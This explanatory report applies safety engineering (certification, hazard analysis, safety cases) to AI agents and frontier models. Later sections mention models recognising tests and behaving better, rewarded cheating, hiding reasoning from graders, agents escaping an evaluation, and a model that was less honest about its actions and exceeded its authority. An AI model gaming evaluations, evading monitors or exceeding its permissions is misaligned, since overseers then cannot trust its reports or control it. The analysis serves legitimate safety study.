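Certification also assumes that the approved product stays the same. If a programmer changes ten lines of conventional code, engineers can trace which functions they affect and concentrate new tests there. Retraining a neural network may change every weight, and engineers cannot tell from the weights alone which answers will change. Military + Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* identifies retraining as a new challenge for certification. An aircraft maker can freeze a model it owns, but the vendor of a rented language model may replace it within months, possibly before the customer has finished checking 30,000 answers.

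### How approval failed for the Boeing 737 MAX

A product can meet the certification rules and still be dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the airflow, although the aircraft had two.

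In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The software met its requirements, so tracing every requirement to code and tests would not have revealed the fault.

Boeing had earlier made the mistake of classifying an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The severity category determines how much evidence a manufacturer must provide, so an error there weakens the certification work that follows. During development Boeing also made MCAS about four times as powerful, and some FAA specialists did not know this. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees.

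The supplier could make the same mistake with its letter tool. If a clerk reads every draft, a manager might classify a wrong date as a minor failure and ask for little testing. That would be wrong for letters in a language the clerk cannot read. EASA (2026) warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and would allow a lighter approach to AI tools only if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

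Certification can still be useful despite its failure on the 737 MAX. Regulators grounded the whole fleet after the second accident, and Boeing had to change MCAS before they let the plane fly again. The new version compares readings from the two sensors, does not activate if they differ too much, and cannot push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had the authority to demand such changes before the accidents, but key staff lacked full information about MCAS. A similar process for AI would need reviewers who get complete information from the developer and are independent enough to challenge its assumptions. Outside auditors may be able to provide some of that independence.

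### Approving updates in advance

Medical device regulation offers a way to handle models that change. In the United States, a manufacturer may need new FDA approval for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But the manufacturer can describe certain future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again.

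The FDA published final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled medical devices in December 2024. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

Suppose the maker of the pneumonia tool described earlier wants to retrain it for new models of X-ray machine. Its plan might require at least 1,000 confirmed pneumonia cases from the new machines, including 300 from the minority group. The updated tool would have to reach 92% sensitivity overall and do no worse than the current version for the minority group. If it failed, the maker would keep the current version. The maker might also use control charts to watch for problems after each release. Extending the tool to detect lung cancer would require a new application.

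If a manufacturer tries many updates, a worthless one may eventually pass the tests by luck, just as a useless drug may appear to work in a trial that measures many outcomes. Developers may also begin to fit their changes to the test images if they use the same ones each time. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require new test data.

Such a plan works best when the manufacturer controls the model and can say in advance what will change. A company that rents a language model may learn only that a new version is available. The company could still run the approved tests before switching, but the change might affect tasks that the tests don't cover. It would also need the vendor to keep the old version running until the new one had passed.

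## System hazard analysis, applied to AI products and agents

A model can pass every test and still contribute to an accident, because the danger may lie in how it interacts with other software and with people. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 missile programs, later developed a theory of such accidents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She argues that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. She treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens when people and software fail to keep the whole system within safe limits.

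The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 is one of the standard examples. Slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, describe what went wrong. The spacecraft used engines to slow its descent, and software was meant to switch them off when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements did not mention this. The software was not supposed to be running at that point, but engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. It interpreted a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. (The lander sent no data during its descent, so this is the most likely explanation rather than a proven one.)

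More dependable sensors or a better processor would not have saved the lander, because the software reliably did what its requirements specified, and that behavior was dangerous in this case. A system can also be unreliable and do little harm, as when an AI agent crashes before it can pay any refunds.

Developers often judge models by benchmark scores, which Kroll and colleagues classify as properties of a component. A model could correctly answer 99% of refund policy questions and still close the wrong account because its operator gave it yesterday's records.

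### Losses, hazards and who controls what

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and John Thomas set out in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), is a method for finding such dangers before an accident. Analysts using STPA examine the commands that people and machines give and the information those commands are based on, whereas in part-by-part failure analysis they examine how each step can go wrong.

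Suppose the electricity supplier replaces its letter tool with an agent, a language model that can act through other software. The agent chats with customers, issues refunds and closes accounts. A supervisor must approve every closure and every refund above £50. If nobody opens a new account for a home within two days of a closure, the supplier cuts off the electricity.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. Here these are injury to a customer, money lost by a customer and money lost by the supplier. They then list the hazards that could lead to them:

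- The supplier closes the account of a household that still lives at the address.
- The supplier pays refunds that it does not owe.
- The supplier keeps money that it owes to a customer.

Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. It is usually a diagram, but a table can hold the same information.

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
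|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Supervisor and agent | Sets spending limits, staffing and targets | Weekly totals of refunds and approvals |
| Supervisor | Agent | Approves or rejects requests | The agent's summary of each request |
| Agent | Customers' accounts | Issues refunds, closes accounts | Chat messages, policy pages and a nightly copy of the billing records |

The table shows two weaknesses. The supervisor sees only what the agent includes in its summary, and the manager has no information on how carefully the supervisor reads it.

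### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The analysts then consider each command. A command can be unsafe if the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late.

| Command | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong time | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | An overcharged customer gets nothing | The agent refunds money the supplier does not owe | The agent refunds a payment before the bank has cleared it | A monthly credit continues after it has repaid the overcharge |
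| Close an account | Bills continue after a customer moves out | The agent closes the account of a household that is staying | The agent closes the account before the final meter reading | Does not apply, because closure is a single step |
| Approve a request | A valid refund waits for weeks | The supervisor approves a wrongful closure | The supervisor approves a refund after the customer has withdrawn the claim | The supervisor stops reading before the end |

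Analysts have to state the context, because a command can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. In its slides, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) recommends naming the controller, the command, whether the controller gave it, and the conditions that make it hazardous. In IPA's example, a computer closes a chemical reactor's water valve while the catalyst valve is open. For the agent, an entry might read "the agent closes an account while the household still lives at the address".

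### Causes and constraints

The last step is to work out why a controller might give an unsafe command. Every controller acts on a model of what it controls, which Leveson and Thomas call its process model. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Thomas (2013) notes that accidents often occur when this model is wrong. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) lists possible causes of unsafe commands, including late or missing feedback, inaccurate sensors, flawed decision-making and conflicting commands from two controllers. Analysts turn each cause into a constraint, a rule that the system must enforce.

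Stale data could cause a wrongful closure. A customer who plans to move on Friday asks the agent to close her account that day. The sale of her house falls through, and at nine on Friday morning she phones to cancel the closure. Staff update the billing system at once, but the agent uses a copy made the night before, and at noon it asks to close the account. The supervisor approves because the summary comes from the same copy and still shows the closure request.

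As a constraint, the software that closes accounts could check the live billing record just before each closure. The supplier could also wait 14 days instead of two before cutting off the supply, and write to the address in the meantime. The longer wait gives some protection against causes nobody has thought of. But a constraint can create a new hazard, so the analysts have to go through the table again. For example, if the billing system is down, closures will stop and customers who have moved out will keep receiving bills.

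A hallucinated policy could cause unjustified refunds. After a storm, customers ask for compensation, but the search function finds no page on the subject. The agent falsely tells them that the supplier pays £45 for any power cut longer than 12 hours. Each payment is under £50, so none goes to the supervisor. By the time the manager sees the weekly total, the agent has paid 2,000 customers £90,000.

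An accuracy test might record this as one wrong answer. The size of the loss depends on the approval limit and how slowly feedback reaches the manager. The payment software could require each refund to match an approved policy and calculate the amount itself. It could also stop paying when unreviewed refunds reach £5,000 in a day, which would have limited the loss to 111 payments even if the policy check had failed.

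An overloaded supervisor could approve wrongful closures and unjustified refunds. Suppose the supervisor receives 400 requests in a seven-hour day. That leaves 63 seconds for each, but a careful reading takes three minutes. The manager expects an empty queue every evening and counts approvals, so the supervisor learns to approve requests after a glance. Telling the supervisor to be more careful would not help, because one person has time to read only 140 requests a day carefully. The constraint is therefore that the system must not send any supervisor more than 140 requests a day. To meet it, the supplier has to hire more people, reduce the number of cases that need approval or let customers wait. The supplier should also show the supervisor the customer's own messages and the live record.

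Kroll and colleagues warn that people are generally poor backups for automation, because someone not actively in control becomes complacent and loses track of the situation. They use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver.

### Enforcing constraints on an agent

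A constraint written only as an instruction in the agent's prompt is of little use, because the model may ignore it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate software that checks each action before the agent can carry it out. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent moves a work meeting because the user has a medical appointment, then reveals what the appointment is for in an email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and the calendar and email tools both work correctly.

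Doshi and colleagues used an adapted form of STPA to derive two requirements for an agent. It must not disclose private details, and it must tell all invitees when a meeting changes. They turned these requirements into exact rules about where data may go and which actions must follow which. The rules block some actions, require others, allow safe ones without asking, and leave uncertain or high-stakes ones for the user to confirm. The researchers want the agent to ask for confirmation only when a decision could lead to a real loss, because people who see too many requests stop paying attention to them.

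Doshi and colleagues then described the system in Alloy, a program that searches a simplified model for sequences of actions that break a rule. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data by email when the constraints were left out, but found none when they were included. The constrained agent could still move meetings and notify people. The proof covers only the simplified model and sequences up to a fixed length. They had not yet built the software for real agents. Their rules also depend on correct labels, since an appointment wrongly marked as public would pass every check.

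### What happened when AI practitioners tried hazard analysis

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked 30 practitioners from six companies what they thought of STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, but only two were engineers, while 11 were researchers and nine were analysts or advisers. In interviews of about an hour, the lead author took about five minutes to introduce each method with an example from outside AI, then discussed it for ten minutes. She alternated which method came first.

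The practitioners thought both methods would bring structure to work that was often improvised. They liked that STPA begins with the people affected and what they could lose. However, they found it hard to decide where a system ends, and doubted that either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. Many expected resistance from product teams, whose employers reward them for launching products. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". None of the participants was an expert in safety engineering and none completed an analysis, so the study is evidence of how attractive the methods seem, but not of whether they prevent harm.

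In a second study, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), the researchers themselves analysed AI models that generate images from written descriptions. They held workshops with 15 artists who used such models and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated them. They then applied both methods to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and an artist's use of that product to plan a film.

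| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe commands from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries, but the entries differed in kind. Both methods revealed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. STPA also revealed problems between teams, including two that a test of the image model alone would have missed. The team responsible for ethical standards might deliver its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. The product team received no feedback from the filter that checked finished images, which could also cause trouble.

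The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, for a total of 60 to 72 hours, not counting the workshops and interviews. The researchers call the results a proof of concept. They compared the lists with published research, but nobody checked how many of the predicted problems occurred in a real product, or how many real problems were missing from the lists.

### Organisations and incentives

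Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers treat safety as a property of models and neglect the organisations that build and use them. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the first part of this claim. It reviews 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy, collected from 257 papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2023. Of these measures, 57% assessed the model, 43% its output and 25% how people interacted with the output, with some measures counted in more than one group. Few covered a full system, and most of those concerned its environmental impact.

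Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Without one, for example, a supplier that measures a 3% error rate in the refund agent's policy answers cannot tell whether to switch the agent off. The researchers also found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users experienced. The review is less informative about current practice because it covers published research rather than companies' internal tests and largely predates AI agents.

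Kroll and colleagues support the second part of their claim with past disasters. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that launching in the cold was dangerous, but pressure to launch prevailed at NASA and its contractor. When an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, the risk department changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Business pressure also affected the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Kroll and colleagues see the same conditions in AI companies, which reward fast releases and may not let safety reviewers stop a release.

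The refund agent could have this problem too. If the manager's bonus depends on an empty queue, the limit of 140 requests per supervisor will probably not last. Kroll and colleagues doubt that appointing an official critic would help unless that person had access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions.

They find a better precedent in site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance on an error budget, which is the amount of failure they will accept. If a service must be available 99.9% of the time, its budget is about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once that is used up, engineers postpone new features. Senior managers can often overrule this, but the process discourages them from doing so. The electricity supplier could similarly agree to suspend the agent's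 power to close accounts after five wrongful closures in three months.

These case histories make the argument plausible but can't show how much each factor raises the risk. Investigators study organisations that had disasters, and many others may have had rushed schedules and bad incentives without having a disaster.

Those who favor improving the models themselves can reply that no surrounding system makes up for an unpredictable component. If the agent invented a policy in one conversation out of five, the supplier would have to check nearly everything it did and would gain little from using it. Payment limits also don't prevent false advice in a chat. This argument is weaker for actions that ordinary software can block, because a spending limit works however the model behaves.

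The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Kroll and colleagues accept that better components are necessary, but do not think they are enough. They also cite research on organisations that have stayed safe with unreliable equipment, but those organisations knew its limitations and actively managed them. An operator can keep a spare for a pump that fails once a month, but it is much harder to prepare for a model whose errors depend on how a customer words a question.

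### Limits of the method

STPA gives no probabilities. It can show that stale data might lead to a wrongful closure, but not how often this would happen, so the supplier needs other evidence to decide which constraints to fund first. But leaving out probabilities avoids the false precision of multiplying invented ratings, and stops analysts from dismissing a hazard because someone guessed it was rare.

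The method also takes experts' time, and someone has to revise the analysis whenever the system changes. Three controllers with a handful of commands are manageable, but an agent with 50 tools would have 200 boxes to consider, before counting the contexts in which it might use each tool.

Analysts can find only the hazards they can imagine, although the table of unsafe commands gives them prompts. What they find also depends on where they draw the system's boundary. If they had left the manager out of the refund example, they might have blamed the supervisor for careless approvals and missed the target that caused them. Rismani and colleagues add in the interview study that analysts cannot use hazard analysis to decide whether a product should exist. The method might make gender-guessing software slightly safer without answering the objections to automating such guesses.

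### When AI helps with the analysis

Language models can draft a hazard analysis in minutes, which would ease the shortage of expert time, but the quality of the drafts is uneven. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites one test in which an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 listed for an STPA, and another in which 64% of a language model's responses contained useful information.

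Siddique is more concerned about how a good draft affects the analyst who reads it. He uses the term "competence shadow" for the hazards that analysts fail to consider because an AI draft has narrowed their thinking. They think in the draft's categories, spend most of their time checking its entries instead of looking for missing ones, and doubt their own findings when the AI has not listed them. Managers who see how quickly the draft appeared may also allow less time for the work.

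His calculation assumes that an expert working alone finds 85% of hazards and an AI tool finds 65%. If the expert reviewed the AI's list with no loss of ability, together they would find about 95%. Siddique then multiplies the expert's chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed by 0.8 for the narrower categories, 0.3 for the time left to search, 0.7 for self-doubt and 0.6 for the shorter schedule:

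0.65 + 0.35 × (0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.68

The expert and the AI together would find 68% of hazards, fewer than the expert alone. Siddique calculates that they would find 90% if the expert finished an analysis first and then asked the AI to look for gaps.

This analysis is theoretical. Siddique chose the values as plausible illustrations and states that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The comparison also favours the expert-first method, because its formula leaves out the shorter schedule. Applying the same factor of 0.6 lowers the expert-first result from 90% to about 67%, slightly worse than starting with the AI's draft. With full time for both, the expert-first method reaches 90% and starting with the AI's draft reaches 70%. In this model, working first without the AI therefore helps only if managers protect the time for it.

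Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. That result makes the shadow credible but does not confirm his percentages, and consultants' tasks differ from hazard analysis.

An AI tool that helps with safety work is a system with controllers and commands, so analysts can apply STPA to it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an analysis that treats the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards identified include a model call that nobody logs, a tampered system description that steers the tool's analysis, and a report that the tool emails while its own checks still show errors.

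## Safety cases from hazardous industries, applied to frontier AI

Hazard analysis gives the electricity supplier a list of dangers and constraints, but someone still has to decide whether the refund agent is safe enough to run. In several hazardous industries, the operator must write a safety case before it can start operating. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

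### Piper Alpha and the duty to argue for safety

Britain began licensing commercial nuclear sites in 1959, two years after a reactor fire at Windscale released radioactive material. Operators had to justify their plants' safety to inspectors, and the documents they wrote developed into safety cases. The offshore oil industry adopted the practice after a much deadlier fire.

On 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and closed the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know this and started the pump when another one failed. Flammable condensate leaked out and exploded. The platform's fire walls could resist a fire but not an explosion, and neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the connected pipelines. The disaster killed 167 people.

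Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. He found that government inspections of the platform had been superficial. An operator could also follow detailed rules about fire walls and pumps without considering what an explosion would do to both. Cullen therefore recommended making each operator responsible for identifying the major hazards of its own platform, showing how it controlled them, and submitting the argument to a regulator. Regulations followed in 1992, and operators can no longer run an offshore installation in British waters unless the regulator has accepted its safety case.

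### A small safety case

The supplier's top claim might be that, for the next six months, the refund agent can close household accounts without an unacceptable risk of cutting off an occupied home. The supplier has to define "unacceptable", perhaps as more than one wrongful closure in 1,000. It then divides the top claim into subclaims and gives evidence for each. It also lists defeaters, which are reasons a step in the argument might be wrong.

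| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The closure software blocks any closure that the live billing record does not support | It made no mistakes in 3,000 test closures | The billing system was working normally during every test |
| Staff enter every cancelled move in the live record within an hour | An audit of 400 phone calls found no delays | The audit covered only calls in English |
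| The agent has no other way to close an account | Engineers reviewed its permissions | The agent could ask an employee to close the account |

The supplier can deal with a defeater by collecting more evidence, such as new tests with the billing system switched off, or by changing the system, for example by making employees' closures go through the same software check. If it does neither, it should record the defeater as a remaining doubt and name the manager who accepted it. If an audit of Portuguese calls showed that the second subclaim was false, the supplier would have to correct the process before using the argument.

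Confidence shrinks as an argument grows. If the three subclaims are independent, all are necessary, and the supplier is 95% certain of each, its confidence in the top claim is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

With 20 such subclaims, certainty in the top claim would be only 36%. To be 95% certain of a top claim that depends on three subclaims, the supplier would need to be about 98.3% certain of each. A subclaim can be false without anyone losing their electricity, so 86% certainty in the top claim does not imply a 14% risk of an accident.

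Whether the subclaims are independent makes little difference here, because confidence in the top claim would be between 85% and 95% however they were related. Independence matters far more when a case relies on several safeguards, any one of which would be enough, because a common-cause failure could defeat them all.

The percentages are usually guesses, so Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in critical computer systems, put more weight on defeaters in their method, Assurance 2.0. Defeaters are reasons to doubt a step in the case. Reviewers look for them at every step, and the case is ready only when its authors have answered every doubt or judged the remaining ones too small to change the decision.

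### The first safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models. Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for these models in 2024 and sorted the arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

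The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, helped turn the idea of AI safety cases into worked examples. In 2024 its researchers contributed to a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about these cases as "nascent".

Most early work concerned the release of a finished model. By October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were emerging earlier, during development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same point about the company's older safety framework, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said OpenAI now writes safety cases before large reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable.

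### What OpenAI wants shown before training continues

OpenAI published its first guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026. The paper calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which is broader than the practice Altman described. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

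A training team first has to argue that the run will not teach the model to misbehave. A model rewarded for cheating on a task will tend to cheat again. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants people and AI agents to review the training tasks, and wants the graders (the software that awards rewards) to penalise cheating. Teams also have to measure how the model behaves, including under worst-case conditions.

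The team must then argue that containment and monitoring would limit the harm if the model misbehaved anyway, and state which risks remain. The requirements listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* include "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that the run has gone badly and explain why. These pre-mortems serve the same purpose as defeaters, provided the team has to answer them.

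Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the argument, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The managers in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case, and their performance reviews should reflect this. OpenAI also wants to be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model, for example to generate data or grade other models, much as a capacitor maker traces a faulty lot.

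The guidelines cover reinforcement learning only. A later post, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to the public. The safety argument changes at each stage. OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how the model behaves. The model's good behaviour matters more after release, when the model has much wider access.

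Anthropic makes a similar argument in its risk reports. In a 2025 pilot report, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. It argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, and that the model's limited abilities and the company's safeguards would make serious sabotage difficult. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but not with every step of the argument.

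Risk reports became a central part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that in the same revision Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An unfavourable risk report would therefore not necessarily stop Anthropic's training. OpenAI's guidelines link the safety argument more directly to permission to continue, but they are also voluntary, and the company can change them.

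### When a model gains the dangerous ability

For years, the simplest safety argument was the inability argument, which holds that a model cannot do much harm. Testers chose tasks somewhat easier than a real attack, and if the model failed them, the developer argued that it would fail at the real attack too. This argument requires no claim about the model's intentions and does not depend on safeguards.

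Even at its best, the argument depends on how hard the testers tried. If a model fails a task in all 30 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 10%. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Better tools or instructions could also raise the rate.

The argument fails altogether once models start passing the tests, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company's safety framework ranks "Critical" cyber ability above "High". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), published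 on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the threshold.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools once it decided that the model might be Critical, without waiting for confirmation. This follows the logic of a safety case, in which the developer bears the burden of proving that a model lacks an ability.

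Two days after the confirmation, the company released Astra with stronger protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) outlines. Since the company could no longer argue that the model was incapable of a serious attack, it had to argue that the protections would stop people from using this ability and that the model would not use it unprompted. Both claims are harder to demonstrate than incapability. A safeguard has to work against every wording of a request, including those that testers never tried, while a model that lacks the ability will fail however the request is worded.

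### Models that recognise tests

A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. This problem does not arise when engineers load-test a bridge or inspect a reactor's cooling system.

Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised no tests, it would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests in a set. If it recognised 90% of them, only 30 would be informative, and its chance of passing all 300 would be about 74%. A clean result would then be weak evidence of safety, and running more tests of the same kind would strengthen it only slowly.

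In a similar case, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust gases on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written that software deliberately, so investigators could look for it in the code. But a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can find this ability by reading its weights.

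OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds beyond which a run may not continue, according to The Indian Express. The thresholds are useful only if the measurement is reliable. Developers can look for recognition in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but a model can recognise a test without writing this down. The guidelines also tell developers to hide that reasoning from automated graders. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to conceal it while still misbehaving.

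This source of evidence may already be weakening. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by former OpenAI safety employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions that one of the three had investigated a drop in how well monitors could use the written reasoning of Astra-class models.

Tests also change after a safety argument has relied on them. On 22 September, less than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) noted in the model's safety documentation that it had updated some alignment evaluations, and added Astra's results on the new versions. A safety case that cited the old results would need another review, just as an offshore operator must revise its case when it changes the platform.

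### Relying less on the model

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby suggest responding differently to weak evidence about a model, by avoiding reliance on it where possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers understand. They suggest this because a rule of critical engineering is that people should almost completely understand the behaviour of any part on which safety depends, and they consider this infeasible for machine learning.

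The supplier's closure software is one of these simpler systems, like the monitor that stops the delivery drone. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that many guards need AI themselves, since a self-driving car must recognise a cyclist to avoid one. In such cases they recommend several different guards, each with a narrow job.

OpenAI is moving partly in the opposite direction, as it expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This may be unavoidable when agents produce more activity than people can read, but the safety case then needs additional subclaims that the guarding model is reliable and does not share the blind spots of the model it guards against.

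Conventional barriers have limits too. After OpenAI's agents escaped an evaluation in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the company concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes a difficulty in applying safety engineering to advanced AI that the incident also illustrates. Engineers first draw a boundary around the system they control and state the conditions outside it. They usually consider harm from intended use rather than from attackers. Learning assurance in aviation depends on a similar statement of conditions. A runway-detecting camera stays within its boundary, but an agent that can discover new routes to other computers may not, and its developer may not know which conditions to list.

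### The Nimrod review and independent challenge

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, should have identified and dealt with this danger.

In 2009, the official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for over 30 years, and that their work mainly documented that belief. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, presented the work as finished with 40% of the hazards still "open" and 30% "unclassified", and neither the defence ministry's team nor its independent adviser objected.

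Nancy Leveson has argued that the safety case format encourages confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. Defenders reply that a safety case can include this search by recording defeaters, which are reasons its argument might be wrong. But the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft listed most of its unfinished work, and this made no difference because nobody with authority insisted on resolving it. Recording defeaters helps only if a reader is willing and able to reject the case.

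OpenAI has begun to bring in such readers. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models, to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Apollo's part. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
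- Demanding tests do not make models attempt subversion.
- Models have not attempted it when OpenAI's own staff used them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

The third claim depends heavily on the last, because if monitors could miss the reasoning, the record might contain no attempts only because nobody noticed them.

The assessors' independence has limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way, but it may tell readers how these restrictions affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

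Challenge from inside a company matters as well, because employees often see a problem first, and a safety case depends on them feeling able to write down a defeater. Jasmine Wang, who had co-led OpenAI's safety case programme, wrote the October letter with two others, a week after OpenAI had dismissed all three. They fear that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals has made their former colleagues afraid to disagree openly or work with outside experts. The letter gives only one side of the dispute.

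David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also left and blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thinks the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices, and there is some evidence for this. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers found the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its authority.

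### Who can reject the argument

The offshore system gives the final decision to a regulator that does not profit from the oil. OpenAI's guidelines give several managers veto power, but all of them work for the company. AISI offers its expertise and does not seek to impose requirements.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that outside auditors with the power to halt development would be enough. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement to interpret confusing evidence, while companies pressed to continue. He thinks they would likely end up approving dangerous development.

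In principle, Cullen's reform addresses this. If an operator cannot make a convincing case, the platform stays shut, so ignorance counts against the operator. Westover predicts that AI auditors would apply the rule less strictly. The Nimrod review supports this prediction, since the adviser in that case did not insist on finished work even for a machine much simpler than a frontier AI system.

He also objects that a rule about releasing dangerous models acts too late, because someone could steal a model, or the methods for building it, before any release. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Safety cases for training runs would apply earlier, but theft would still be a risk, so they would have to cover the company's security against it.

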